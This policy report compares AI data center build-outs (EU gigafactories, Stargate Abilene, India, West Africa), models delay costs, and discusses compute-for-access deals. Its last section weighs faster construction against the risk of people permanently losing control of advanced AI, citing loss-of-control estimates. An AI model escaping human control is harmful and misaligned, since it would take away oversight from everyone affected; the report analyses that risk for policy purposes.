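The European Union announced plans for large AI data centers, which it calls gigafactories, in February 2025, three months before the Emirati campus. It was still waiting for companies to bid for them while G42 was finishing its first buildings in Abu Dhabi. Slow construction in Europe hardly changes when more capable AI arrives, because builders elsewhere buy the chips. It mainly affects how much computing power Europe has and what Europe can offer American developers in return for access to their models.

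### The gigafactories and Stargate Abilene

The EU wants up to seven gigafactories, four with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three with at least 100,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, got its first chips the same month the EU received its first expressions of interest.

| Date | Stargate Abilene | EU gigafactories |
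|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | First Nvidia chips arrive | 76 non-binding proposals |
| December 2025 | About 100,000 chips running | Formal call still in preparation |
| July 2026 | Four of eight buildings running | Bidding opens |
| September 2026 | Six buildings running | No winners yet |
| Early December 2026 | Probably all eight running | Deadlines now December 30 and February 4 |
| Mid-2028 or later | | First sites due to open |

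Phillips-Robins and colleagues say Abilene started operating 13 to 16 months after construction began. By September 10, 2026, the six finished buildings had 618 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to 764,000 H100 chips, and Epoch AI estimated that the last two would be running by November. That is somewhat later than the mid-2026 completion date that Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI scrap planned 600MW Abilene expansion* gave in March. The article also reported that plans for a further expansion had collapsed.

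If Abilene's later buildings resemble the first two, each of its eight buildings holds around 50,000 chips, for a total of about 400,000. A large gigafactory would then have as many chips as two of those buildings. All seven gigafactories at their minimum sizes would have 600,000 chips, and chips bought for 2028 should be better than Abilene's.

The gigafactories fell behind schedule before any of them needed a grid connection. In 2025, companies proposed 60 sites in 16 countries, and the European Commission planned a formal call for the fourth quarter, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Reports ‘Very High Momentum and Interest’ in AI Infrastructure*. The EU first had to pass a new regulation, and the call did not open until July 30, 2026. Three weeks before the November 12 deadline, nobody had bid, and the EU moved the deadline to December 3, according to Economía Digital's *Europa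 amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Bidders often wait until the last moment, so the lack of bids alone is weak evidence that companies had lost interest.

The EU has since extended both parts of the tender again. It moved one deadline to February 4, 2027, so that national governments could finish their budget procedures, according to *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the EU supercomputing body that runs the tender. It moved the other to December 30 to give bidders more time (El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026)). The EU still hopes to choose the winners in early 2027, and their gigafactories should begin operating within 18 months.

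Funding is also a difficulty, because €20 billion of the €30 billion program is meant to come from private investors. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU has committed only €1 billion so far, which national governments must at least match, and that another €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget. The EU has promised to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than pay for construction. It will spend up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments must buy at least as much. Investors therefore have to pay for everything upfront and find other customers for most of the capacity, whereas Abilene had OpenAI as its customer from the start.

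Private companies can build in Europe without this program. Mistral, for instance, invested billions in data centers in Sweden and France in early 2026. The program's delays matter less as more companies do this.

### Grid queues and permits

Private builders mostly have to wait for electricity, because few grids have enough to spare for a large data center. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that getting a grid connection takes up to seven years in Germany and five to seven in the United Kingdom, though only about three in Scotland. In the United States it usually takes one to three years, but it can take up to seven in Northern Virginia.

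Many projects in these queues will never be built. Developers file speculative requests, or request power for the same project in several places, so grid operators plan for demand that may never arrive. People in the industry say that developers drop about two-thirds of requests when operators ask for money. Real projects also need new power lines and large transformers, and the transformers take more than two years to arrive in North America, sometimes five.

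Grid operators plan for the few hours when demand is highest, so they have spare capacity the rest of the time. The International Energy Agency estimates that the United States and the EU could accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new data centers if these reduced their demand on the grid 1% of the time. Data centers could do this by using batteries or moving work to another site.

American builders wait less partly because they can pick a state with favorable rules and burn gas on site until the grid connection is ready. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American data center can open in 18 months this way, compared with 30 if it waits for the grid. They write that without on-site power, American timelines would look more like Germany's. European builders can also burn gas on site, but this pollutes and usually costs more than grid power. Turbines are also scarce, and the manufacturer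 GE Vernova says it has sold out through 2028.

Permits are harder to compare, because much of the early planning happens out of public view. Abilene received its first gas turbine permit within two weeks of applying. Finland is fairly quick because its authorities consider several permits together. France has prepared sites in advance, and Britain's AI Growth Zones are supposed to speed up planning decisions and shorten grid waits by up to five years. Germany can also build fast when it has to. Leicht (2026) points out in *The Moonshot* that it built liquefied gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 gas crisis.

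### The Carnegie model of a 100-megawatt data center

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to find out what delays cost a builder. It values the same 100-megawatt data center in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the model, a large cloud company pays for the project from its own profits and fills it with Nvidia GB200 chips. The model accounts for the costs of equipment, construction, power and staff, each country's taxes, the time it takes to get power, twelve years of revenue, and the value of the business at the end of that period. Each country's result is the average of two cases, one in which the builder waits for the grid and one in which it starts with gas.

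Each chip earns $10 an hour at first and is busy 70% of the time. Its price per hour then falls as newer chips appear, and the owner replaces it after four years. On these assumptions, the American data center is worth about $10 billion.

| Change to the American data center | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
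| State tax breaks end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariff on servers | $172 million |

Delay is so expensive because investors value money less the later it arrives. The model discounts future income by about 6% for each year of waiting. A project worth $10 billion today would be worth $10 billion ÷ 1.06 = $9.43 billion if everything happened a year later, a loss of $570 million. This is close to the loss in the model, so waiting alone explains nearly all of it. A developer that falls behind its competitors because it lacks chips could lose much more.

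Differences in wages or land prices have less effect, because most of the money goes to chips and other computing equipment, which cost about the same everywhere. The ranking of countries therefore largely follows time to power. The UAE ranks first at about 22 months, not counting any effects of the war with Iran, and the United States second at 24. Britain takes 34 months, South Korea 40, and Germany, which ranks last, 42.

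Small changes can reorder the list. With another year's delay, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. If India built a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second.

The exact positions deserve little confidence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues set the timelines by judgment, based on completed and announced projects, and have only moderate-to-low confidence in those outside the United States. Their estimate for the Indian grid relies mainly on two projects. The timelines start only after a project has its main permits, which makes countries with slow permitting look better than they should. The model also assumes the same revenue everywhere, but a 5% rise in revenue would add 8.5% to a data center's value, more than the UAE's advantage over the United States.

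The conclusion that time matters more than electricity prices may also be wrong for Britain, where industrial power costs about three times as much as in the United States. In the model, each 100% increase in the American price costs $441 million, so paying three times as much would cost about $880 million, while a ten-month delay would cost less than $543 million. This rough calculation suggests that faster grid connections alone would not make Britain competitive.

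### What slow building costs a country in access

The builder can avoid these losses by going to another country. The slow country can still use AI that runs abroad, so its risk is that access may become difficult. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht distinguishes three dangers for countries that import AI: the seller may raise prices, limit supply or cut them off.

Domestic data centers do little to protect a country from high prices. The best protection against those is being able to switch suppliers. Data centers help more in a shortage, provided the country has a right to use them. That help matters because countries can't stockpile AI output the way they stockpile oil and gas. If a foreign supplier cuts off a country's access to its model, data centers help only if the country has another model to run on them.

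A delay reduces this protection even if the project eventually opens at full size. *Datacenter Delusions* (Leicht, 2025) projected that the gigafactories and France's own projects would provide perhaps 2% of the world's compute in early 2027. If global compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the same amount of compute arriving 18 months later would be only about 0.5% of the total. Newer chips would make up some of the difference.

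Phillips-Robins and colleagues think hosting data centers has wider benefits. A government can tax them, which may become important if AI shifts income from wages to company profits. It can also require foreign operators to work with local partners or keep certain data in the country. An operator that has spent billions there is also easier to inspect and negotiate with. They compare hosting to membership of OPEC, the group of oil exporters. They argue that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute would give a country or bloc influence if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline.

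The tax argument is weaker when countries compete by waiving taxes. India offers foreign operators a 20-year tax holiday, which could be worth more than half a billion dollars for a single 100-megawatt site. The argument about influence applies to the EU only as a bloc, since even combined, its members have a small share of the world's compute.

A foreign-owned data center also doesn't give its host control of the models inside. The owner and the developer decide which models run there, and a model that no longer receives updates soon falls behind. Even the gigafactories could have this problem. Open Future notes that their main customers at first may be large international cloud companies, and that these companies' services may not have to meet the program's conditions on European control.

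### Whether governments have a use for the compute

Leicht doubted in 2025 that most governments knew what they wanted to do with their new data centers. He described four possible aims. A country might run only its most sensitive or urgent applications at home, such as managing a power grid, or it might run all the AI its population uses. It might also train specialized models on military or other confidential data, or train frontier models. Each aim needs a different number of chips, and often different kinds of chips and buildings. A country could also export computing power as others export oil, but he thought this would take about 5% of the world's supply of computing power.

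Most planned national projects had the equivalent of 100,000 to 500,000 H100s and no clear plan for any of these aims. Leicht called this position "No Man's Land". A gigafactory with 100,000 GB200 chips would be equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, within that range.

One reply is that a government doesn't need a grand strategy if it can rent out the chips at a profit. Leicht thought countries with expensive energy would lose customers to American and Gulf data centers, and he pointed to low and unstable rents for older chips. Those rents had risen by 2026, however. Leicht had allowed that a severe shortage could make even inefficient data centers profitable, and this seems to have happened. But a profitable data center doesn't give its host country access to AI if the highest bidder for the chips is an American company serving customers elsewhere.

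Supporters can also argue that governments have to build before they know exactly what they will need, because construction takes years and demand can grow within months. This is convincing for ordinary inference, which can run in almost any modern data center, but less so for secret military work, because the necessary protection is hard to add to a finished building.

In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers (sizeable economies without their own frontier developer) can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This would take a lot of inference, which could run abroad if the supply were reliable. A country could therefore offer its data centers in exchange for that supply, a purpose missing from Leicht's 2025 list.

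### How a compute-for-access deal would work

In a compute-for-access deal, a country hosts or powers data centers in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier AI models. Leicht explained the idea in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. For example, a country might offer Anthropic a 1-gigawatt site that has permits and a power supply and can open within two years. A cloud company would pay for the buildings and chips. In return, Anthropic would promise that any model it sells in the United States will also go on sale in the host country on equal terms.

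This promise would not make AI cheap or unlimited. If Anthropic rationed a model at home, the host's companies would face the same limits. The host could also ask for a fixed share of the site's capacity, but that would be a much larger concession. A tenth of the site would be 100 megawatts, which by the Carnegie estimates could initially earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Anthropic might agree to sell that capacity to local customers at market prices, but it would be very unlikely to provide it for free.

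The host's main bargaining advantage is speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that most costs grow in proportion to a data center's size, so delaying a one-gigawatt site by a year would cost about $5.4 billion. A host that can open the site a year before the next-best location can ask for something in return. Leicht thinks a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years would be a good basis for a deal.

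A typical German project takes 18 months longer than an American one and would leave the developer almost $9 billion worse off per gigawatt. Germany would have to compensate the developer before it could ask for anything in return. This is probably the most direct way in which slow construction causes a country to lose access. A typical British project has the same problem to a lesser degree, and also faces expensive electricity.

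Slower construction in the United States would help these countries, because European sites would look better if American ones took another year. Leicht expects developers to want some capacity abroad anyway, in case Americans turn further against data centers. But such deals would also let developers avoid an American slowdown, which people who want to slow AI would see as a drawback.

### If the company or the US government breaks the deal

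A developer that runs short of chips might release its next model in the United States first and make the host wait. The host could demand a penalty, but money would not give its companies access to the model. A better contract would let the host take over part of the site's capacity and offer it to another supplier. It would also define equal treatment precisely, including release dates, prices and usage limits. Leicht warns that AI exporters can always claim some practical constraint that a contract does not cover.

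A contract offers less protection against the US government, because an American company has to obey an export order even if it has promised a foreign customer otherwise. Leicht expects the company to lobby for an exemption to avoid losing a site it had invested billions in. He therefore prefers agreements with companies to agreements with the US government, which can reopen a technology deal over an unrelated dispute.

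Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the June 2026 cut-off would not have violated such an agreement, because Americans lost Fable too. He wants insurance against a model being available to the American market but not to allies, and he doubts that security worries would often lead to this. He argues that a model any American company can buy without strict checks cannot be all that dangerous. But the June order applied only to foreigners, so officials had already tried to do what he considers unlikely.

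He agrees that hosting data centers would not be enough to get access to restricted models such as Mythos. Companies and agencies in the host country would also have to meet American security standards, probably including limits on their ties to China. Japan's banks got access to Mythos without offering a data center, so security may matter more than compute for access to restricted models.

No existing agreement seems to guarantee equal access, and Leicht said in the interview, while Fable was offline, that he knew of none that did. Stargate Norway had the beginnings of such an arrangement, but OpenAI partly withdrew and Microsoft took over the construction. Britain had a technology agreement with the United States that included data centers. In December 2025, the United States brought food safety standards into the talks, and OpenAI later backed out of its British Stargate project, citing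 copyright rules and energy prices. The UAE could not ask for much beyond the chips. These deals came before the restrictions of 2026, and Leicht expects future ones to include access, but the idea is still untested.

### A frontier model owned by allied countries

Middle powers could also build their own frontier model, which no American company or official could switch off. Leicht estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years. That includes $275 billion to $300 billion for some 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power, and about $25 billion to buy the useful parts of existing companies such as Mistral and Cohere. He admits that his numbers could be far off.

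The total comes to $125 billion a year, less than Meta may invest in 2026. The EU, Canada and Australia would probably have to start without Britain, Japan and South Korea, which still have closer ties to Washington. Governments would commit their money at the start and could not withdraw it. They would own the new company, much as European governments once backed the aircraft maker Airbus. The company would operate like an American AI developer, and officials would not direct its research.

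Europe would still face slow construction under this plan. Three million chips is five times the minimum for all seven gigafactories, and they would need more than twice the power capacity that Europe 2031 forecasts for the whole continent at the end of 2026. Leicht would spread the sites among countries with spare power, including Australia, France, Finland and Spain.

The United States could also obstruct the project, which would rely on American chips and on the American coding agents that researchers now depend on. Washington could retaliate with tariffs or reduce its security cooperation. The allies could threaten in return to withhold equipment that chipmakers need, especially machines from the Dutch company ASML, but they would have to stay united. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion to the price. He does not expect the project to happen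 and would try compute-for-access deals first.

The project raises a safety concern because it would add another competitor at the frontier, which would make a joint pause harder to arrange. It might not increase total compute much, since while chips are scarce, most of its 3 million chips would otherwise go to other buyers. Public ownership could make this developer easier to restrain, but governments that had spent $500 billion to catch up would be reluctant to stop.

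*The Future's Not Set*, guywj's reply to Leicht, proposes a cheaper plan in which the same countries combine their influence over the chip supply chain to negotiate frontier access. If the countries could not stay united, they would find out before spending $500 billion. However, this plan would need the same unity among allies, and an agreement reached under pressure could break down once the United States found other suppliers.

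Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* recommends a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier. Leicht objects that such a model might cost nearly as much as a frontier model and would not help with work where being a few months behind is decisive. A slightly older model would be good enough for most other work. Leicht himself suggests in *Import Imperatives* that European allies could keep a developer such as Mistral as a joint fallback, though they would still need enough data centers to run its models.

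## Access in low- and middle-income countries

Few low- and middle-income countries could help pay for a frontier model or offer Anthropic a gigawatt of power in return for access. Most of their people use AI that runs abroad, if they use it at all. Fast construction elsewhere may help them by making AI cheaper, but lower prices only help people who have electricity, an internet connection and a model that understands their language.

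### Compute by income group

The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* compares compute in developing countries with compute in richer ones. It groups countries by income per person. India, for example, is lower-middle-income, while Brazil and China are upper-middle-income.

| Share of the world total | High-income | Middle-income | Low-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | about 18% | about 73% | 9% |
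| Data centers that rent out space, in megawatts (June 2025) | 77% | 23% | under 0.1% |
| Capacity of the 500 fastest supercomputers (June 2025) | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| Secure internet servers (2024) | 91% | 9% | about 0% |
| Purchases of US cloud computing exports (2023) | 84% | 16% | 0% |

China has almost a third of the middle-income countries' data center capacity. Excluding China, low- and middle-income countries have 65% of the world's people and 16% of its data center capacity. None of these measures counts AI chips. The data center figures leave out sites that companies such as Google build for themselves, and an internet server may only host a website. The gap in AI chips is probably wider, because 72% of recent AI compute is in the United States.

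Researchers at Oxford checked where cloud companies offer AI chips. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* reports that they found specialized AI data centers in only 32 countries. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives 33, of which 24 had chips suitable for training. A newer directory, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, covered 75 large sites in August 2026, all in North America, Europe and Asia. The OECD's *AI compute*, which uses a method similar to the Oxford study's, warns that this method shows whether a chip is available in a place but not how many there are.

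### India's data centers and public chips

India is building data centers fast, mostly for customers abroad. Its 2026 budget gives foreign cloud companies that use Indian sites a tax holiday until 2047, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon have committed $80.5 billion, according to ANI's *India Rises as Global Data Centre Hub Amid US, Europe Capacity Crunch* (2026). A bill from August is meant to ease the rules further, according to Business Today's *New Tax Bill targets data centres, electronics manufacturing* (2026).

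India had about 1.5 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2025, four times as much as in 2020, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). In *Hyperscaler Heaven*, Rhodium Group expects that capacity to at least triple in the next three years.

Land and construction are cheap, but a typical project can need 30 to 40 approvals, and buying land is slow. Supplying power is also difficult. In the second quarter of 2026, India wasted 11% of its solar output because the grid could not carry it. Data centers also need electricity at night, when it will probably cost more.

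Indian researchers and startups can rent chips through the IndiaAI Mission, a public program in which the government pays part of the cost and private companies own and run the chips. The program has more than 38,000 chips, according to *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026). With the largest subsidy, a user pays as little as 70 rupees ($0.80) per chip-hour. International cloud companies charge $3.67 to $4.10 an hour for an A100, an older Nvidia chip, according to a July 2026 brief from the Indian Institute of Science's Centre for Society and Policy. Amazon's cloud business helped fund the brief.

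Despite these prices, many of the chips are idle. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reported in March that users were running only a fifth of them. By August, the government had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 subsidized projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). If all 38,000 chips were installed, they could deliver that in about ten days. In October, an official told reporters that domestic demand was too low and that the chips' owners should be able to sell computing time worldwide, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government will also buy five years of computing time on the next 10,000 chips so their owners can count on some income.

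Telecom Live blames slow installation, a slow allocation process and users' lack of money. A committee has to review every request for a subsidy, and an expert panel that meets in batches is too slow for a startup that needs chips within a week. That may explain why, two weeks after the official's complaint, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian AI companies were struggling to get chips, memory and power. Another possible reason is that many of the public chips are H100s, and some companies may want newer ones.

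India's public chips are too few, and too scattered among their owners, to train a frontier model, so Indian teams are working on smaller ones. The government has chosen 20 proposals for support, and the wider program has produced 20 AI tools already in use. Sarvam AI, a developer with subsidized chips, now plans to run open-weights models, including Chinese ones, for customers, as Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan explain in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* Indian firms can also buy access to American models over the internet, on whatever terms the developers and the US government allow.

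Rhodium Group expects Chinese developers to be keen to rent idle chips in India as long as American export controls do not clearly cover remote use. If they did, a program meant to widen Indian access would speed up frontier development in China.

### Data centers in West Africa

Sub-Saharan Africa has 16% of the world's people and 1% of its rented data center capacity. Africa as a whole has over 140 data centers, but most are in Nigeria, South Africa, Egypt and Kenya, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). The company MainOne has built elsewhere, opening sites in Accra, Ghana, and Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire. According to the paper, these sites improved connections across the region.

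African companies and researchers have mostly had to use AI that runs in Europe or the United States. Better connections help people reach that AI but do not provide AI chips. A larger project led by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa would spend $500 million on five data centers, but it would meet only a fraction of demand, according to TechRepublic's *Global Divide*. At Abilene's cost per gigawatt, $500 million would buy about 16 megawatts.

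Unreliable electricity is a major obstacle to building more data centers. The World Bank warns that a data center without enough local customers can become expensive and underused, as India's experience with its public chips suggests. The bank recommends that small countries consider sharing regional data centers.

### From more capacity to wider use

New data centers in Texas will help a teacher in Ghana only if the extra capacity lowers the price of AI and the lower price leads people who could not afford it before to start using it. Leicht's argument about scarcity concerns the first step, since poor countries are the most likely to be outbid while chips are scarce.

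The evidence on prices is mixed, since chip rents rose in 2026 while Mythos became much cheaper. A teacher preparing lessons seldom needs the newest model, and abilities that older models already had keep getting cheaper. Construction has contributed to these price cuts, but so have better methods and chips, and nobody has separated their effects.

Serving these countries at their present level of demand would take little capacity. Lower-middle-income countries bought 2% of America's recorded cloud exports in 2023, or roughly $170 million out of $8.3 billion. The statistics probably miss most foreign sales, since the recorded total equals only 4% of the three big cloud companies' revenue. Still, the low share suggests that poor countries could use far more AI without noticeably worsening the shortage.

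AI use is less closely tied to local data center construction than one might expect. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025), a Microsoft paper, estimated that 15% of the world's working-age people used AI in mid-2025. The UAE and Singapore led with 59% each, while South Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa had lower rates. Singapore reached that rate even though it had earlier paused new data centers to protect its grid, but it is rich and well connected, and it already had many data centers. The estimates also rely on data from Microsoft's own products, which cover some countries poorly.

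Cloud companies build in middle-income regions where they see customers. Six large providers had 17 cloud regions (clusters of data centers) in Latin America in January 2026, up from eight in 2023, according to S&P Global (2026). Latin America was the fastest-growing developing market for American cloud exports between 2019 and 2023. The World Bank attributes this growth mostly to the region's relatively mature digital economy, so demand may have drawn the data centers there, rather than the data centers creating the demand.

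India's program is the closest thing to a test of the second step. It offered chips at between a fifth and a third of the international price but did not find enough users. The test is imperfect because the program serves people who build AI products and makes many of them wait for approval. A cheaper chatbot might spread much faster, but price cannot be the only obstacle. Basic chatbots are already free, yet *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) cites a United Nations estimate that only about 5% of people in many low-income countries use AI, compared with two-thirds or more in rich ones.

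### What more chips do not fix

Internet access is the firmest limit on who can use AI. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI foundations* (2025) reports that 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 54% in lower-middle-income countries and 93% in high-income ones. Even if every internet user in low-income countries used a free chatbot, almost three-quarters of the population would still go without one.

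Income limits access even for people who are online. A $20 monthly subscription would cost someone who earns $100 a month a fifth of their income. At half the price, it would still cost a tenth, and they would also have to pay for a phone, data and electricity.

Companies and governments also need skilled staff. Outlook Business' *Govts and tech firms are expanding AI infra* points out that a chip is useless to an organization that lacks the data, software and security to run an AI system on it. People who learn these skills often leave for better-paid work in richer countries.

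Language is an even harder problem. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, and the languages of poorer countries have far less text to train on. Charukeshi Bhatt, one of Singh's co-authors, warns that a model may answer a question about farming or local law fluently but apply the logic of another culture, and the user may have no way to check. An Indian campaign to collect voice recordings from the public has produced fewer than 80,000 usable samples. More compute can help a developer train on such data only after someone has recorded it.

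Some useful tools avoid several of these obstacles. An app that recognizes crop diseases from a photo can run on the farmer's phone, with little data and no distant data center. Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms, needs few resources, and African courts with a similar legal tradition are now trying it. Many governments adapt open-weights models to their own languages, which costs far less than training a frontier model, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. They therefore depend on companies that publish weights, and a safety rule against publishing weights would hurt these countries more than most.

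### Exposure to AI's risks without access

Konark Bhandari, another of Singh's co-authors, cites an argument that countries such as India may suffer AI's harms while gaining little, and may face adversaries who have frontier models. Cyberattacks are the clearest case, because a criminal with a capable model can attack a hospital in Accra from anywhere, whether or not the hospital can afford that model for its defense. Even the wider Mythos program of June left out most of the world's governments.

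The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income ones. But these averages can hide large losses in places that sell services abroad. If an American bank automates work it used to buy from Bengaluru, the jobs disappear even if nobody in Bengaluru uses AI. The gains may also go to other countries. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, argues that countries with the chips and the developers can tax them, while those that rent computing power fall further behind.

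Concerns about access in low- and middle-income countries can support either slower or faster construction. With slower construction, a hospital that can't get a frontier model benefits if attackers get theirs later, and a country held back by power cuts loses little if chips arrive a year late. But a slowdown would also delay cheaper models that schools and clinics in these countries could use, and those models may matter more where teachers and doctors are scarce.

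### What governments and researchers there ask for

India hosted the fourth global AI summit in February 2026, the first in a developing country, and turned the discussion from safety toward use. The first summit's declaration, signed in Britain in 2023, referred to AI safety 15 times. The Delhi declaration did not contain the word "safety", according to Tejas Bharadwaj in the collection by Singh and colleagues. It used the phrase "secure and trusted" AI instead. The 92 countries that endorsed it included the United States and Britain, so the change was not just a demand from poorer countries. One of the summit's working groups still proposed a shared collection of safety tests for developing countries, which often cannot afford to evaluate models themselves.

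Many low- and middle-income countries have little say in the rules for AI. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) argues that poor connectivity and a lack of compute keep their researchers out of AI development, which weakens these countries' position in negotiations over AI governance.

Indian experts disagree about how fast to build. The Centre for Society and Policy wants large clusters of AI chips, long-term subsidies and agreements with other governments to secure supplies. Sahdev would spend less on chips and more on language data because chips, unlike language data, get cheaper without India's help. The government's economic survey warned in 2026 that rapid construction could severely strain the grid and groundwater. Adarsh Ranjan, also writing with Singh, wants binding limits on the use of both before more data centers are built. These objections concern the pace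 of construction in India and have little bearing on the pace of frontier AI.

Local opposition could slow construction too. Indian states have offered cheap land and power in return for jobs that, in Rhodium Group's view, data centers cannot provide. Rhodium Group expects residents to object more as they see the capacity go to foreign customers. It also expects India to ask the United States for reliable access to frontier models in return for closer cooperation, and India's new data centers make that request harder to refuse.

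## Ways of weighing the safety risk against the access risk

Anyone deciding how fast to build AI data centers has to compare two harms. Faster building may slightly raise the chance of a disaster that would affect everyone. Slower building is more likely to cause harm, but that harm would be smaller and fall mainly on countries without their own frontier developers. A simple rule shows which estimates the choice depends on.

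### A decision rule and two opposite answers

Faster building is worth it if:

access gained × value of that access > added chance of catastrophe × cost of a catastrophe

"Access gained" means frontier access that people would otherwise have had later or not at all. For the safety risk, only the risk added by faster construction counts. Someone who sees a 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, but expects slower construction to leave it at 20%, should enter zero. A rough estimate of the added risk is the number of months by which faster construction brings dangerous AI forward, multiplied by the risk that each lost month of preparation adds.

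| Input (all numbers invented) | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| People who gain frontier access | 1 billion | 200 million |
| How much sooner they get it | 2 years | 2 years |
| Value per person per year | $500 | $500 |
| Total value of the access gained | $1 trillion | $0.2 trillion |
| How much sooner dangerous AI arrives | 2 months | 10 months |
| Added chance of catastrophe per month | 0.01 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |
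| Cost of a catastrophe | $2,000 trillion | $2,000 trillion |
| Expected cost of the added risk | $0.4 trillion | $10 trillion |
| Answer | Build faster | Build more slowly |

Three inputs differ between the sets, each by a factor of five, and changing any one of them reverses the first set's answer. If only 200 million people gain access, the benefit falls to $0.2 trillion, half the expected cost. If AI arrives 10 months sooner, or each month adds 0.05 points of risk, the expected cost rises to $2 trillion, twice the benefit. Nobody knows these inputs to within a factor of five. Estimates of how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI differ by a factor of three, and nobody has measured the risk per month.

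Many people also refuse to put a price on a catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) therefore reports risk and lost services separately. It models an AI company that divides its compute among customers, safety research and research on more capable models. In its scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to get from automating programming to beating top experts at nearly everything. The chance that people permanently lose control of it is 75%. If the company first spends all its compute on safety research and then follows the same development path, the chance falls to 8%, but customers get nothing for the first two years and lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

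On those numbers, the delay is worth it if the loss from a catastrophe would be more than about a fifth of the value of five years of AI services (13 ÷ 67). Almost everyone would agree that it would be. But the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the 8% depends on how productive safety research is, which Gan says nobody knows. If the same delay reduced the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, the loss from a catastrophe would have to be more than 130 times the value of those services to justify it.

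Gan's plan also relies on continued construction. In his scenario, a company's compute grows fourfold each year, so a company that starts a year late can repeat the original research with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. If construction had stopped, it would still need half. Someone who believes the highest estimates of risk could therefore want more data centers, along with a strict rule on what companies do in them.

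### Why people disagree about the inputs

Some of the disagreement is about whether extra time makes AI safer. Gan distinguishes the danger of running a model, which adds up month by month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, which depends on the size of the step. Slower progress spreads the same steps over more months. Unless people use the extra time for safety work, each step is just as dangerous, and the danger from running the models in between adds up for longer. People who agree that AI is extremely dangerous can therefore still disagree about slower building, because some expect the time to go into safety research and others expect companies to waste it.

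People also disagree about how long each harm would last. The losses of access in 2026 were short. Fable was offline for less than three weeks, and the EU's cybersecurity agency waited five months for Mythos. Human extinction would be permanent, and a complete loss of control over AI might be too. But a country could fall so far behind that it never caught up. If slower building denied a billion people access to AI for 30 years, the access side of the rule would be $15 trillion, more than the expected cost in the second set.

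Leicht warns in *Cut Off* that countries with frontier access might become much wealthier and safer than those without it. He notes that the uneven gains from earlier industrial revolutions led to mass migration, renewed conflicts and unstable democracies. Someone who expects this to happen again, and to last, can reasonably call exclusion a catastrophe. But people in the excluded countries would still be alive and might recover, which is a good reason to rank exclusion below extinction. The risk of exclusion also doesn't automatically favor faster building. If the United States used new data centers to gain a lead nobody could close, fast American construction could itself cause the exclusion.

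The answer also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only people alive today, all of whom will eventually die without some medical breakthrough, and concludes that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In the paper's online introduction, he says he left out the aim of minimizing the risk to humanity as a whole, which could change the answer. Someone who gives weight to future generations would count extinction as a far greater loss.

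Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best course is to develop superintelligence quickly but pause briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he turns 65, so concern for existing people does not lead everyone to Bostrom's conclusion.

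The people who decide may accept more risk than others would. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent can easily look like a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more. A company's owners receive much of the profit if things go well but bear only a small part of the harm if they don't. For governments, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game theory analysis, finds that the key variable is the cost of losing control. Under certain conditions, a halt to superintelligence is in a country's own interest.

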